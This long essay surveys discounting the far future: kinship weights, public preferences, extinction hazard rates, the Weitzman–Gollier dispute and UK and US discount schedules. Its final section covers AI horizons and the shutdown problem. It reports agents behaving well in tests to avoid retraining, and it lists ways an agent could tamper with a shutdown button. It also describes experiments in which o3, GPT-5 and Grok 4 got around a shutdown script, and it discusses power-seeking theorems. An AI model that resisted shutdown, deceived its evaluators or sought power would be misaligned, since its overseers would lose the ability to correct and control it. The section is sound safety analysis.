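Ten thousand years contain about 400 generations, but a weight based on kinship would stop falling early. Kinship adds to the concern we owe any stranger, and that concern remains when the tie has faded. A constant δ of 1.5% cuts the weight to 1/1,710 after 500 years. Anyone who used kinship to justify that rate would also have to put one of us ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight should never drop below 1/500.

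Suppose every future person gets a weight of at least 1/500, plus an extra weight that halves with every 25-year generation, as genetic relatedness does. After nine generations, or 225 years, the extra weight has also fallen to about 1/500. A few generations later it is negligible, and the total stays at almost exactly 1/500 for the rest of the ten thousand years. Without the minimum, the weight would fall to about 4×10⁻¹²¹ by the end.

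The difference matters for project B, whose benefits start in ten thousand years. With only the natural risk of extinction, B was worth about 78,000 units at δ = 0. Under the kinship weights, B is worth about 155, while project A, with its fifty years of benefits, is worth about 27. So a planner with quite strong family loyalty would still choose B, but the same planner would choose A if the hazard rate were 0.01%, because B would then be worth only about 7. Mogensen accepts that discounting for kinship doesn't remove the worry about excessive sacrifice, since a large enough future population could still dominate the decision.

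In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends the bolder view that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000.

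A δ of about 0.26% is enough to fit this intuition, but it is unclear what people are reacting to. Seventy years is plenty of time for somebody else to disarm the missile or evacuate the town, and people may half-believe that somebody will, even though the story rules it out.

Lloyd's explanation is based on which events people can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people in the first town in five days' time can influence nearly all the same events. People in the second town in seventy years will be too late to influence many of them. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same events creates a relationship that, like friendship or shared nationality, makes people owe each other more. He admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap. If the future is very long, seventy years is a tiny part of the period either group can influence, so it is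 hard to see why the overlap should differ much. The explanation also gives no extra protection to beings without duties of their own, such as animals, however near in time they are.

Lloyd agrees with Mogensen about the distant future. We have a general duty to save anyone, which remains after the extra duty to nearer people has faded, so the weight levels off above zero. He thinks no delay is long enough to justify saving one person today over a billion people later.

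Beard and Kaczmarek add an argument from fairness. If later people will be richer, it may be fair to leave them the cost of helping the poor of their own time, much as we expect more of a billionaire today than of a wealthy Victorian. They would include this concern in δ, because they think η should measure only how quickly extra consumption loses value. But the argument gives no reason to discount if growth stops, and it would give later people more weight if they turn out to be poorer. It also fails for dangers that only people alive now can prevent, since no later generation can reverse an extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek think that a preference for present welfare probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

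### What people actually prefer

A government might discount the future because its citizens do. According to what Parfit calls the Argument from Democracy, if most voters care less about the further future, a government that ignored their view would be paternalistic or authoritarian. Robinson, in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes a related argument from consumer sovereignty, based on how people divide their income between spending and saving at the going interest rate.

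Nordhaus also suspected that philosophers were imposing their own values. He accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and attributed Stern's low rate of pure time preference (δ) to British utilitarianism. Mogensen points out that John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference, and that Nordhaus's own climate model uses one set of preferences for the whole world.

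Whether a government should follow its voters is a separate question from whether the voters are right. A voter deciding what to support can't settle the second question by looking up what the majority wants. Also, nearly all the people a ten-thousand-year plan affects have no vote on it.

Much of people's impatience also concerns their own lives. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) uses the example of a basketball fan who cares more about the Knicks in 2022 than in 2030. If satisfying preferences is good, the fan's preference counts, however odd it is. Between generations, the earlier and later benefits go to different people, so no single person's preference could settle the trade-off.

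A society need not be impatient just because its citizens are. Crooked Timber's *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* (2007) considers people who all prefer to have more welfare when young than when old, and reaches the preliminary answer that society's δ should still be zero. Suppose everyone lives for two periods and gives welfare in the second period half the weight of welfare in the first. If there is always one young person for each old person, a benefit of one unit to everybody alive is worth 1 + 0.5 per pair, whether it comes in 2030 or in 12,030. Impatience affects how much the young should get compared with the old, but it doesn't make one date more important than another.

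Lloyd cites opinion research by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient about their own lives were, if anything, less impatient about public policy. This gives some support for separating the two kinds of preference.

When researchers ask directly about other people's lives, the answers depend on the question. Lloyd discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year, and 80% chose saving 100 lives in each of three generations over saving 300 in the present one. But Frederick also asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2%. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves ten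 more people. Frederick warned that merely asking people to choose between present and future lives may suggest to them that they should discount. A δ of zero and one of 1.2% lead to very different plans over ten thousand years, so these answers would give very little guidance to a government that wanted to follow public opinion.

Experts also disagree about δ. Greaves lists values of 2% from the economist Martin Weitzman and 1.5% from the UK Treasury for the first thirty years, while most moral philosophers favour zero.

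Even if preferences justify some discounting, they may not justify one constant rate. *Discounting Discounting* (Goodin 1982) examines four arguments for discounting and finds only two plausible, neither of which supports the same rate for all periods and all goods. Goodin adds that people can't trade some goods for others, so policymakers can discount those goods only in their own terms. Health may be an example, since wanting a holiday this year rather than next doesn't help much in comparing a child's asthma now with another child's asthma in 2090.

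### Caring less about one's own distant future

Parfit's work on personal identity suggests a reason to discount within a single life. Memories, intentions and character traits connect a person to her later self, and many of these connections fade over the decades. If they are the reason for her special concern for her own future, she can reasonably care less about herself at eighty than about herself next year. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers roughly this the best justification for discounting, because less of you will be around in the more distant future. People seem to feel something similar. Lloyd mentions experiments in which people's mental picture of their future self was often closer to their picture of another person than to their picture of their present self.

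The effect would be large for a mind that lived for millennia. If it lost 2% of its remaining connections each year, 13% would be left after a century and fewer than two in a billion after a thousand years. It might then have no more reason to provide for itself in ten thousand years than to provide for a stranger, though it would have no less, because its later self could suffer just as much. The speed of the decline would depend on how much the mind changed, so a century of dreamless sleep would make no difference. A mind that kept its memories and character intact would have no reason of this kind to discount.

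Many people who accept this argument also care about continuity, an unbroken chain of connections from each day to the next, which can last even when no direct connection to the distant past survives. Ahmed argues that an agent who cares about both direct connections and continuity will discount in a way that others can exploit. Suppose half of the agent's concern depends on continuity, which lasts, and half on direct connections, which fade by 2% a year. Its concern falls by 1% over the next year but hardly at all between years 500 and 501. The agent would therefore pay a little to exchange a benefit in year 500 for one in year 501 that is half a percent larger. When year 500 arrived, it would pay again to change back.

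This kind of fading does not support a positive δ between generations. Neither someone born in 2100 nor someone born in the year 12,000 will have any of our memories, so by this measure they are equally distant from us.

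## The case for discounting only for risk and uncertainty

A planner can reject pure time preference and still discount. The planner counts the welfare of someone in the year 12,000 in full, then multiplies it by the chance that anyone is alive then, because people who never exist can't benefit from a project. Extra goods are still worth less to future people if growth makes them richer, but the planner discounts their welfare itself only for risk.

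### Survival as a discount factor

A constant hazard rate has the same effect on a plan as a δ of the same size, as long as the plan doesn't change the risk. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction per century and a 63% chance per thousand years.

Ordinary deaths are far more common than extinction, but someone who cares equally about all her descendants need not discount for them if births replace them. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show this in *The Paradox of Doom* with a model in which each person dies with probability m a year, and everybody dies together with probability M. A purely selfish person discounts at roughly m + M, because she loses her future either way. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants also counts births, at a rate b, so her discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). In a constant population, (1 − m)(1 + b) = 1, so only 1 − M remains.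 If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, the selfish person's rate is about 1.1% and the other person's is 0.1%.

Despite the identical arithmetic, M and δ differ in kind. δ expresses a judgement about value, whereas M is an estimate of a fact, which a planner can get wrong, revise or act to change. The right M also depends on who benefits. A project to protect wild animals needs the chance that the animals survive, which may be higher than the chance that people do. (An action's effects can also fade while civilisation survives, which M doesn't measure.)

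### A dangerous period

We have little reason to expect the hazard rate to stay constant for ten thousand years. Many people who worry about extinction think we live in a "time of perils". They think humanity acquired the power to destroy itself before it had the institutions to control that power, and that the risk will drop sharply if we get through the next few centuries. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six.

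If all of that risk were risk of extinction, it would be about 0.18% a year. If the risk stays at that rate forever, project B, whose endless benefits start in ten thousand years, is worth about seven millionths of a unit. If it stays there for only two centuries and then falls to a natural background rate of 0.001% a year, B is worth about 63,000 units. Project A, with its fifty years of benefits, is worth about 48 units in both cases. The choice between them depends almost entirely on what happens to the risk after the year 2200.

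Several things could reduce the risk. Astronomers can track asteroids, countries can agree to limit weapons, and settlements on other planets would make it harder for one disaster to kill everybody. But people have to guard against old threats indefinitely, while new technologies create new ones. As those technologies become cheaper, more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe. The future will be safe only if protection improves faster than the threats grow and remains in place afterwards.

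The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) how much the case for preventing extinction depends on such a drop. Let each century of survival be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. The chance of getting through this century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

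Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

Removing this century's risk completely gains the value of one century, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. A higher risk makes the same fractional cut more likely to save us, but it also shortens the future we can expect, and these two effects cancel.

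One century is still worth a lot. In the earlier hypothetical, $1 billion either saves 250,000 people with bednets or lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If r is one in six and a century contains about ten billion lives, lowering the risk saves about 600,000 lives in expectation. That is more than bednets save, but only by a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 4,000 when we assumed the future held 10¹⁴ lives.

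A time of perils changes the result. If the risk falls to a lower level r′ straight after this century, surviving this century is worth v/r′ and the gain is frv/r′, so prevention is more valuable when the current risk is higher. The table shows the gain, in centuries of value, from removing this century's risk entirely when the risk is one in six during the dangerous period.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
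|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1,667 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 804 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 53 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

So prevention has astronomical value only if a short period of danger is followed by very low risk. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Settling other planets, for instance, would help against asteroids but less against dangers people create, and it may take too long.

His argument is weaker against someone who is unsure how the risk will change. If a planner gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise expects the risk to stay constant, removing this century's risk is still worth about 18 centuries, nearly all of it from the favourable case. Defending the modest value fv requires near certainty that the risk will never become very low.

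### Does danger make prevention less attractive?

Growiec and Prettner argue that hazard-rate discounting can increase the risk of extinction. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely should give the future less weight, which makes long-term investments less attractive to them, including investments in avoiding extinction. The danger then grows, and people become even more impatient. Because people in this model respond to the risk they believe in, a public warning about extinction could backfire.

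The model supports this for protection that takes a long time to arrive. If a defence system will take two centuries to build, the chance that anyone survives to use it is 69% when the risk is one in six per century, but only 25% when the risk is one in two. The model also supports this for protection that lasts. Halving the risk in every century, starting now, gains v/r, which is the value of a hundred centuries when the risk is 1% but of only six when it is one in six.

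Growiec and Prettner allow an exception to the paradox when people believe that a measure will reduce the risk, since they can then approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception covers most of what anyone would call prevention, so the paradox doesn't imply that danger discourages prevention in general. By Thorstad's algebra, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv, however high the risk is. The paradox applies better to broad investments such as basic research or education, which would help future people if there are any but do little to ensure that there will be. The paradox is also a theoretical result, and Growiec and Prettner did not test how people respond to warnings.

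### An unknown rate falls with time

Nobody knows the hazard rate to within the few thousandths of a percentage point that a ten-thousand-year plan requires. A planner should therefore average the weights that the plausible rates imply, because the weights multiply the benefits. In an argument that Greaves calls "celebrated", Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that averaging the rates themselves is a mistake.

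Suppose the rate is constant, but equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year. The expected weight on year t is

½e^(−0.0001t) + ½e^(−0.01t).

The effective average rate is the constant rate that would give the expected weight at time t. It equals the negative of the natural logarithm of that weight, divided by t.

| Years ahead | Weight at 0.01% | Weight at 1% | Average weight | Effective average rate |
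|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.607 | 0.801 | 0.44% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.368 | 0.679 | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.00005 | 0.452 | 0.079% |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 4×10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.184 | 0.017% |

The rate starts near the simple average of 0.505% and falls towards 0.01%. After a thousand years, nearly all of the average weight comes from the 0.01% case. Over ten thousand years, the uncertainty only halves the weight that a planner certain of the low rate would give. Discounting at 0.505% throughout would give a weight of 10⁻²², which is smaller by a factor of more than 10²¹.

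For extinction, the discount rate falls because survival is evidence that the hazard rate was low. If civilisation is still here in a hundred years, the probability that the rate is 0.01% rises from 50% to 73%, and after a thousand years it is above 99.99%. The hazard rate is constant in this example, but the planner allows for what people would learn about it by surviving.

With equal odds on the two rates, B is worth about 1,840 units and A about 45. B is still worth more if the low rate has a probability of only 1.1%. The planner therefore has much less need for a precise estimate, but the plan depends on the lowest rate that the planner takes seriously. Even a 1% chance that humanity faces only the natural risk of 0.001% a year adds about 900 units to B, far more than A's total value. A planner who distrusts arguments based on small chances of vast futures has the same reason to distrust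 this one.

Thorstad's argument still applies under this kind of uncertainty. If the risk is constant but unknown, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv at every possible level of risk, so the average gain is also fv. Weitzman's result makes distant benefits more valuable, but cutting today's risk gains more than fv only if the risk may be high now and low later.

### Weitzman against Gollier

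Weitzman was writing about rates of return on capital, and his method of averaging caused a long dispute after the economist Christian Gollier (2004) reversed the calculation. Suppose capital will return either 0.01% or 1% a year forever, with equal odds, and people learn which just after they decide on a project. The project costs k now and pays one unit in year t. Weitzman converts that later unit into today's money at each rate and takes the average. Gollier instead converts today's cost into the money of year t. Invested elsewhere at rate r, the k units would grow to ke^(rt), so the project's one unit has to exceed the average of ke^(rt) across the two rates.

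The two methods give very different results, although they seem equivalent and neither calculation contains an arithmetic error. A unit in ten thousand years is worth 0.18 units now on Weitzman's calculation and 7×10⁻⁴⁴ on Gollier's. In Gollier's version, the 1% case dominates because it compounds fastest, so the effective rate over ten thousand years is 0.993%.

They resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). Each method adds up money across two possible worlds, although an extra unit of money does not produce the same welfare in both. The remedy is to compare welfare. With δ at zero, the expected gain from the project is the average of

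u′(c_t) − k u′(c₀),

where u′(c₀) and u′(c_t) are the welfare from an extra unit of consumption now and in year t. People who save optimally adjust their consumption until u′(c₀) = e^(rt)u′(c_t) in each world. We can use this to write the same gain in two ways:

u′(c₀)(e^(−rt) − k) or u′(c_t)(1 − ke^(rt)).

The bracketed part is Weitzman's test in the first expression and Gollier's in the second. The two tests always agree once the welfare terms are restored.

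Weitzman left out u′(c₀), the marginal utility of consumption today. This doesn't affect the result if people consume the same amount today in both worlds, as they do when η = 1. But u′(c_t), the marginal utility in year t, can be left out only if people in that year are equally rich in both worlds, which is hard to believe after ten thousand years of returns at 0.01% in one and 1% in the other. Gollier and Weitzman conclude that the discount rate should fall over time towards its lowest possible value.

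The effective rate falls with delay only if the uncertainty is about something lasting. If chance picked a new rate every year, high and low years would balance out, and the effective rate would stay near 0.5%. The dispute doesn't arise for extinction, because the chance of surviving to year t is the average of the chances under each possible hazard rate. A planner whose rate falls with delay may later abandon its plans, but that is a separate problem.

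### Government schedules

The UK introduced falling discount rates in the Green Book in 2003, and many other governments followed. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets an initial discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The rate then falls because the future values of these inputs are uncertain. For projects that last more than 50 years, officials also repeat the calculation without δ.

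Later in the year, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a lower and flatter schedule in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury. They also proposed a separate schedule for "social insurance" projects, such as preparing for pandemics, whose benefits are greatest when society is in trouble. Each rate in the table applies only to the years in its row.

| Years ahead | HM Treasury, February 2026 | The same without δ | Freeman and Groom, standard | Freeman and Groom, social insurance |
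|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.14% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| 126–200 | none | 1.71% | none | none |
| 201–300 | none | 1.29% | none | none |
| After 300 | none | 0.86% | none | none |

The government has since lowered the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

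Freeman and Groom's evidence only partly supports Weitzman's argument. In British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, ordinary ups and downs in growth are too small and too short-lived to make the discount rate fall over time. The rate falls substantially only if growth might shift to a lasting new level, which many of the people they surveyed expect. Even then, it drops by about 0.75 percentage points over a century and hardly at all afterwards.

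Freeman and Groom explain that the 1% for catastrophic risk has covered existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. It is easily mistaken for a yearly chance of extinction, which would mean a 63% chance that nobody is left in a century. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but treat it as an adjustment for the fact that most public projects deliver more when society is already doing well, and so when extra benefits matter less. Social insurance delivers more when society is doing badly, so they give it a risk adjustment of −0.5%, which lowers its discount rate.

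None of these schedules suits a plan for ten thousand years. Even without δ, a rate of 0.86% after year 300 gives the year 10,000 a weight below 10⁻³⁸. HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) notes that, since 2018, standard calculations have stopped at 125 years. Freeman and Groom want officials to replace discount rates beyond that point with an explicit analysis of welfare, because tiny changes in the assumptions would otherwise determine the result. They give the same advice for nuclear decommissioning.

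The United States briefly had a falling schedule too. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. The default rates then fell from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, which criticises the reversal, gives the older rates as 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. A benefit a century away has a weight of 0.14 at 2%, 0.05 at 3% and 0.001 at 7%. However, the 2003 version lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate when effects fall on later generations.

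The Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) sets separate rates for uses such as deciding whether to lease or buy. These rates are in effect through December 2026 and don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

### What buyers pay for distant rents

Most financial contracts end within a few decades, so market prices reveal little about how people value the distant future. Property in England, Wales and Singapore is an exception, because buyers can often choose between a freehold, which lasts forever, and a leasehold, which lasts for a fixed period, sometimes as long as 999 years. A freehold is worth more than a 100-year lease on an identical home only because of what the home provides after year 100. The price difference therefore shows what buyers will pay today for benefits that start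 a century from now.

Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel used this difference in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015). They compared sale prices in the UK and Singapore, adjusting for differences between the homes. Leases with about 100 years left sold for at least 10% less than freeholds, while those with more than 700 years left sold for about the same. They concluded that buyers discount benefits a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

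If rents grow at g a year and buyers discount them at r, the years after T account for a share e^(−(r−g)T) of the freehold's value. With r at 2.6% and g at 0.7%, that share is 15% for T = 100. If r were 6%, which is closer to the overall return on housing, the share would be 0.5%, and few buyers would notice the difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease. The price gap between freeholds and long leases is evidence that people discount distant income at a lower rate than near income, as we would expect from Weitzman's argument.

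This evidence doesn't show how much people care about later generations, because a buyer who expects to sell in ten years only has to consider what the next buyer will pay. Fees and legal restrictions may also lower leasehold prices, which would make the benefits after year 100 look more valuable than they are. Rents are risky and tend to be higher in good times, so an even lower discount rate might be appropriate for a safe or protective investment.

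The prices are also compatible with very different ten-thousand-year plans. If r − g stayed at 1.9%, everything after the first thousand years would make up less than a hundred-millionth of a freehold's value. Buyers would pay almost the same price even if the true rate after year 1,000 were half as high.

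## The case for giving AI systems short horizons

The case for giving AI systems short horizons is about safety. An agent that expects reward far into the future loses a lot if people switch it off or change its objective, so it has more reason to stop them. This argument doesn't depend on what we owe to people in the distant future, so someone who counts all times equally can still refuse to build an AI system that does. For example, a government might plan the burial of nuclear waste over ten thousand years and use software whose objective ends when it has finished checking a drawing.

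### A proposal to ban long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, consider a reinforcement learning agent that plans over a long horizon far more effectively than people can and aims to maximise a reward that people control. If people withhold the reward at some point, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control, if it gets the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. For example, an agent that runs a factory for its output over the next century would have an incentive to stop its owners from replacing it in year three if that would reduce output, whether or not anyone had trained it with rewards.

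Developers normally look for dangerous behaviour by testing, but Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to uncover it in a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. One reason is that if misbehaving in a test leads to retraining, an agent that plans far ahead does better by behaving well until the test is over. They therefore propose that the law should forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

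A regulator could not identify these agents from γ alone, since even γ = 1 gives a short horizon when episodes are short. A trained model's preferences may also differ from its training objective, so a regulator would have to examine how the model behaves as well as how its developer trained it.

### The patience theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, derives a similar conflict from assumptions about an agent's preferences. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up at an earlier step to influence the button at a later one. The theorem applies to any agent that meets five conditions:

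- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other prospects are available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Its preferences are complete: given any two prospects, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either would decide the matter.
- It cares only about how well it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown happens.
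- It is patient in at least some cases, meaning that it would accept a loss now for a large enough gain later, and would refuse a gain now that cost it too much later.

The proof is short. To illustrate it, suppose that an agent whose goal is to discover facts can follow any of these plans.

| Plan | Facts today | Facts tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 10 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 |
| Grab | 7 | 0 |
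| Shutdown | 5 | Shut down before it can start |

A moderately patient agent prefers Invest to Steady and Steady to Grab. If it likes Steady at least as much as Shutdown, then by transitivity it prefers Invest to Shutdown, so it would give up two facts today to stay on and find ten tomorrow. If it prefers Shutdown to Steady, it must also prefer Shutdown to Grab, so it would give up two facts today to make sure that somebody switches it off. In both cases it would give up facts to influence whether the button is pressed, and it can avoid this only by breaking one of the conditions.

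The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down. Thornley considers an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, which is a modest amount of patience to expect of a useful researcher. This agent would give up all 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

With exponential discounting, we can calculate exactly how much reward an agent would give up to avoid being shut down. Suppose the agent receives 1 unit of reward per step for as long as it runs, and nothing after shutdown. The rewards after the current step are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), so the agent would give up any amount less than that to prevent a shutdown at the next step. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to a 0.1% chance of shutdown at every step.

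| γ | Worth giving up to avoid certain shutdown at the next step | Worth giving up to remove a 0.1% chance of shutdown at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 99,010 |

An impatient agent has almost no reason to worry about a small chance that people will switch it off. A very patient agent would give up nearly as much to remove that chance as to avoid certain shutdown, because over a long enough future the chance grows to near certainty. If it acts once a second and has an effective horizon of ten thousand years, it would give up about 3×10¹¹ units of reward, which is everything it could earn in that time.

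The theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to tamper with the button, and whether it actually does so depends on whether it can by giving up less. Thornley therefore regards training impatient agents as promising, but he points out that every increase in patience makes an agent both more useful and willing to give up more. People then have to make sure that tampering always requires the agent to give up more than it would accept.

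Developers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because an agent can keep people from using a button in many ways. It might mislead or threaten them, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. An agent trained against some of these may learn to avoid only those. Its dislike of tampering may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity, and a patient agent values such opportunities more.

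### What a request to shut down tells the agent

Thorstad (2026) re-examines Thornley's conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concentrating on the shutdowns that matter most, when people ask an agent to stop because its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Thornley's basic model includes a shutdown button but leaves out the request, which gives the agent information. If the operators of a chemical plant urgently tell an agent to stop, the agent should consider it more likely that continuing would kill people. An agent that cares even moderately about people's lives may then prefer to shut down, although it would have preferred to continue without the request.

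Thorstad adds that an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it ignored a request. Such an agent violates a condition of another of Thornley's theorems, which assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about whether it tampered.

The patience theorem doesn't use that condition, so the objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does affect how much the theorem should worry us. In the example above, a request might lead the agent to prefer Shutdown to Steady. The theorem then implies that the agent would accept some loss to bring about its own shutdown, which is harmless if people have just asked for it. The danger arises only if the agent still prefers to continue after an urgent and well-explained request. Thorstad argues that the difficulty of making agents do exactly what we want doesn't show that they will care so little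 about us. That is a fair point about the present arguments, but it gives no assurance about an agent whose values nobody has been able to check.

Experiments show that resistance to shutdown doesn't require a long horizon. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and kept working 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over any other. Thorstad also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

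The models probably behaved this way just to finish the task, or because they misread which instruction mattered more. The task was a short list of problems, so a horizon of an hour would have been long enough for this behaviour, though a horizon that short limits what an agent can gain by it.

### Patience and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) contains older theorems about power in general. It defines an agent's power in a situation as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The theorems concern which actions are best for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, and some hold for every γ between 0 and 1. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of all those after another, at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action. But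 few environments have the exact symmetry this requires.

The result about shutdown holds in many more environments, but Turner and colleagues prove it only for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on lets it settle in many others, the best of which is usually better than shutdown. For γ close to 1, they conjecture that the best behaviour tends to involve accumulating resources at the expense of other agents.

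Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut down now, or walk down a corridor of 100 squares and then settle forever in the best of nine rooms. Shutdown, each square and each room are assigned a random reward between 0 and 1. The probability that shutdown is the better choice is then ½ − 0.4γ¹⁰⁰. With γ = 0.9 it is 50%, because the rooms are too far away to matter. It falls to 35% at γ = 0.99, to 14% at γ = 0.999 and to 10% at γ = 1. If the rooms were only one step away, it would already be 14% at γ = 0.9. A low γ therefore reduces an agent's incentive to seek power that takes a long time to acquire, but not its incentive to seek power that is close at hand.

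Researchers disagree about how far these theorems apply to real systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent that wants to save the whales can seek this kind of power without harming anyone.

He also shows that the counting argument is easy to reverse. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the agent does best by entering it under most ways of assigning rewards. If real agents would do this, developers have an easy solution. But if they would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, we can't predict much about their behaviour from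 the number of states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Perhaps most shufflings of a nurse's values would make her a bad nurse, but nobody would predict her behaviour from that. Counting the shuffled versions matters only if training could easily have produced one of them instead.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later proved a theorem meant to provide that link with training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its behaviour in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to gives another function that is just as likely. When γ is high enough, shutdown is a mistake under this second function. If there are many such states, the agent will probably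 avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, since trained models carry over what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the older view without using γ. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are unknown to us. If one choice leaves open every prospect that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the choice expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to take it and will make some sacrifice or accept some risk to do so.

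Most real choices open some options and close others, and we often can't rank them by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and dreads the tenth will choose the first kind, which guarantees a good result. An agent that wants only one of the ten will choose the second, because its chance of success is then 25% instead of about 11%. We can't rank the two kinds of power in a way that predicts an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

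Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky. The protection a short horizon gives also depends on how quickly an agent could take control. An agent that cares only about this week won't try if it would need decades to accumulate enough power, but a one-week horizon gives much less protection if the agent could succeed within the week.

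### Ways to shorten the horizon

In the simplest design, the objective counts everything equally until a fixed end date, say 30 days from now, and ignores everything afterwards. An agent that earns one unit a day would give up nearly 30 units to avoid shutdown at the start, but only one when a single day remains. The end has to be a calendar date, because an agent whose objective runs "until the task is finished" can gain by never finishing.

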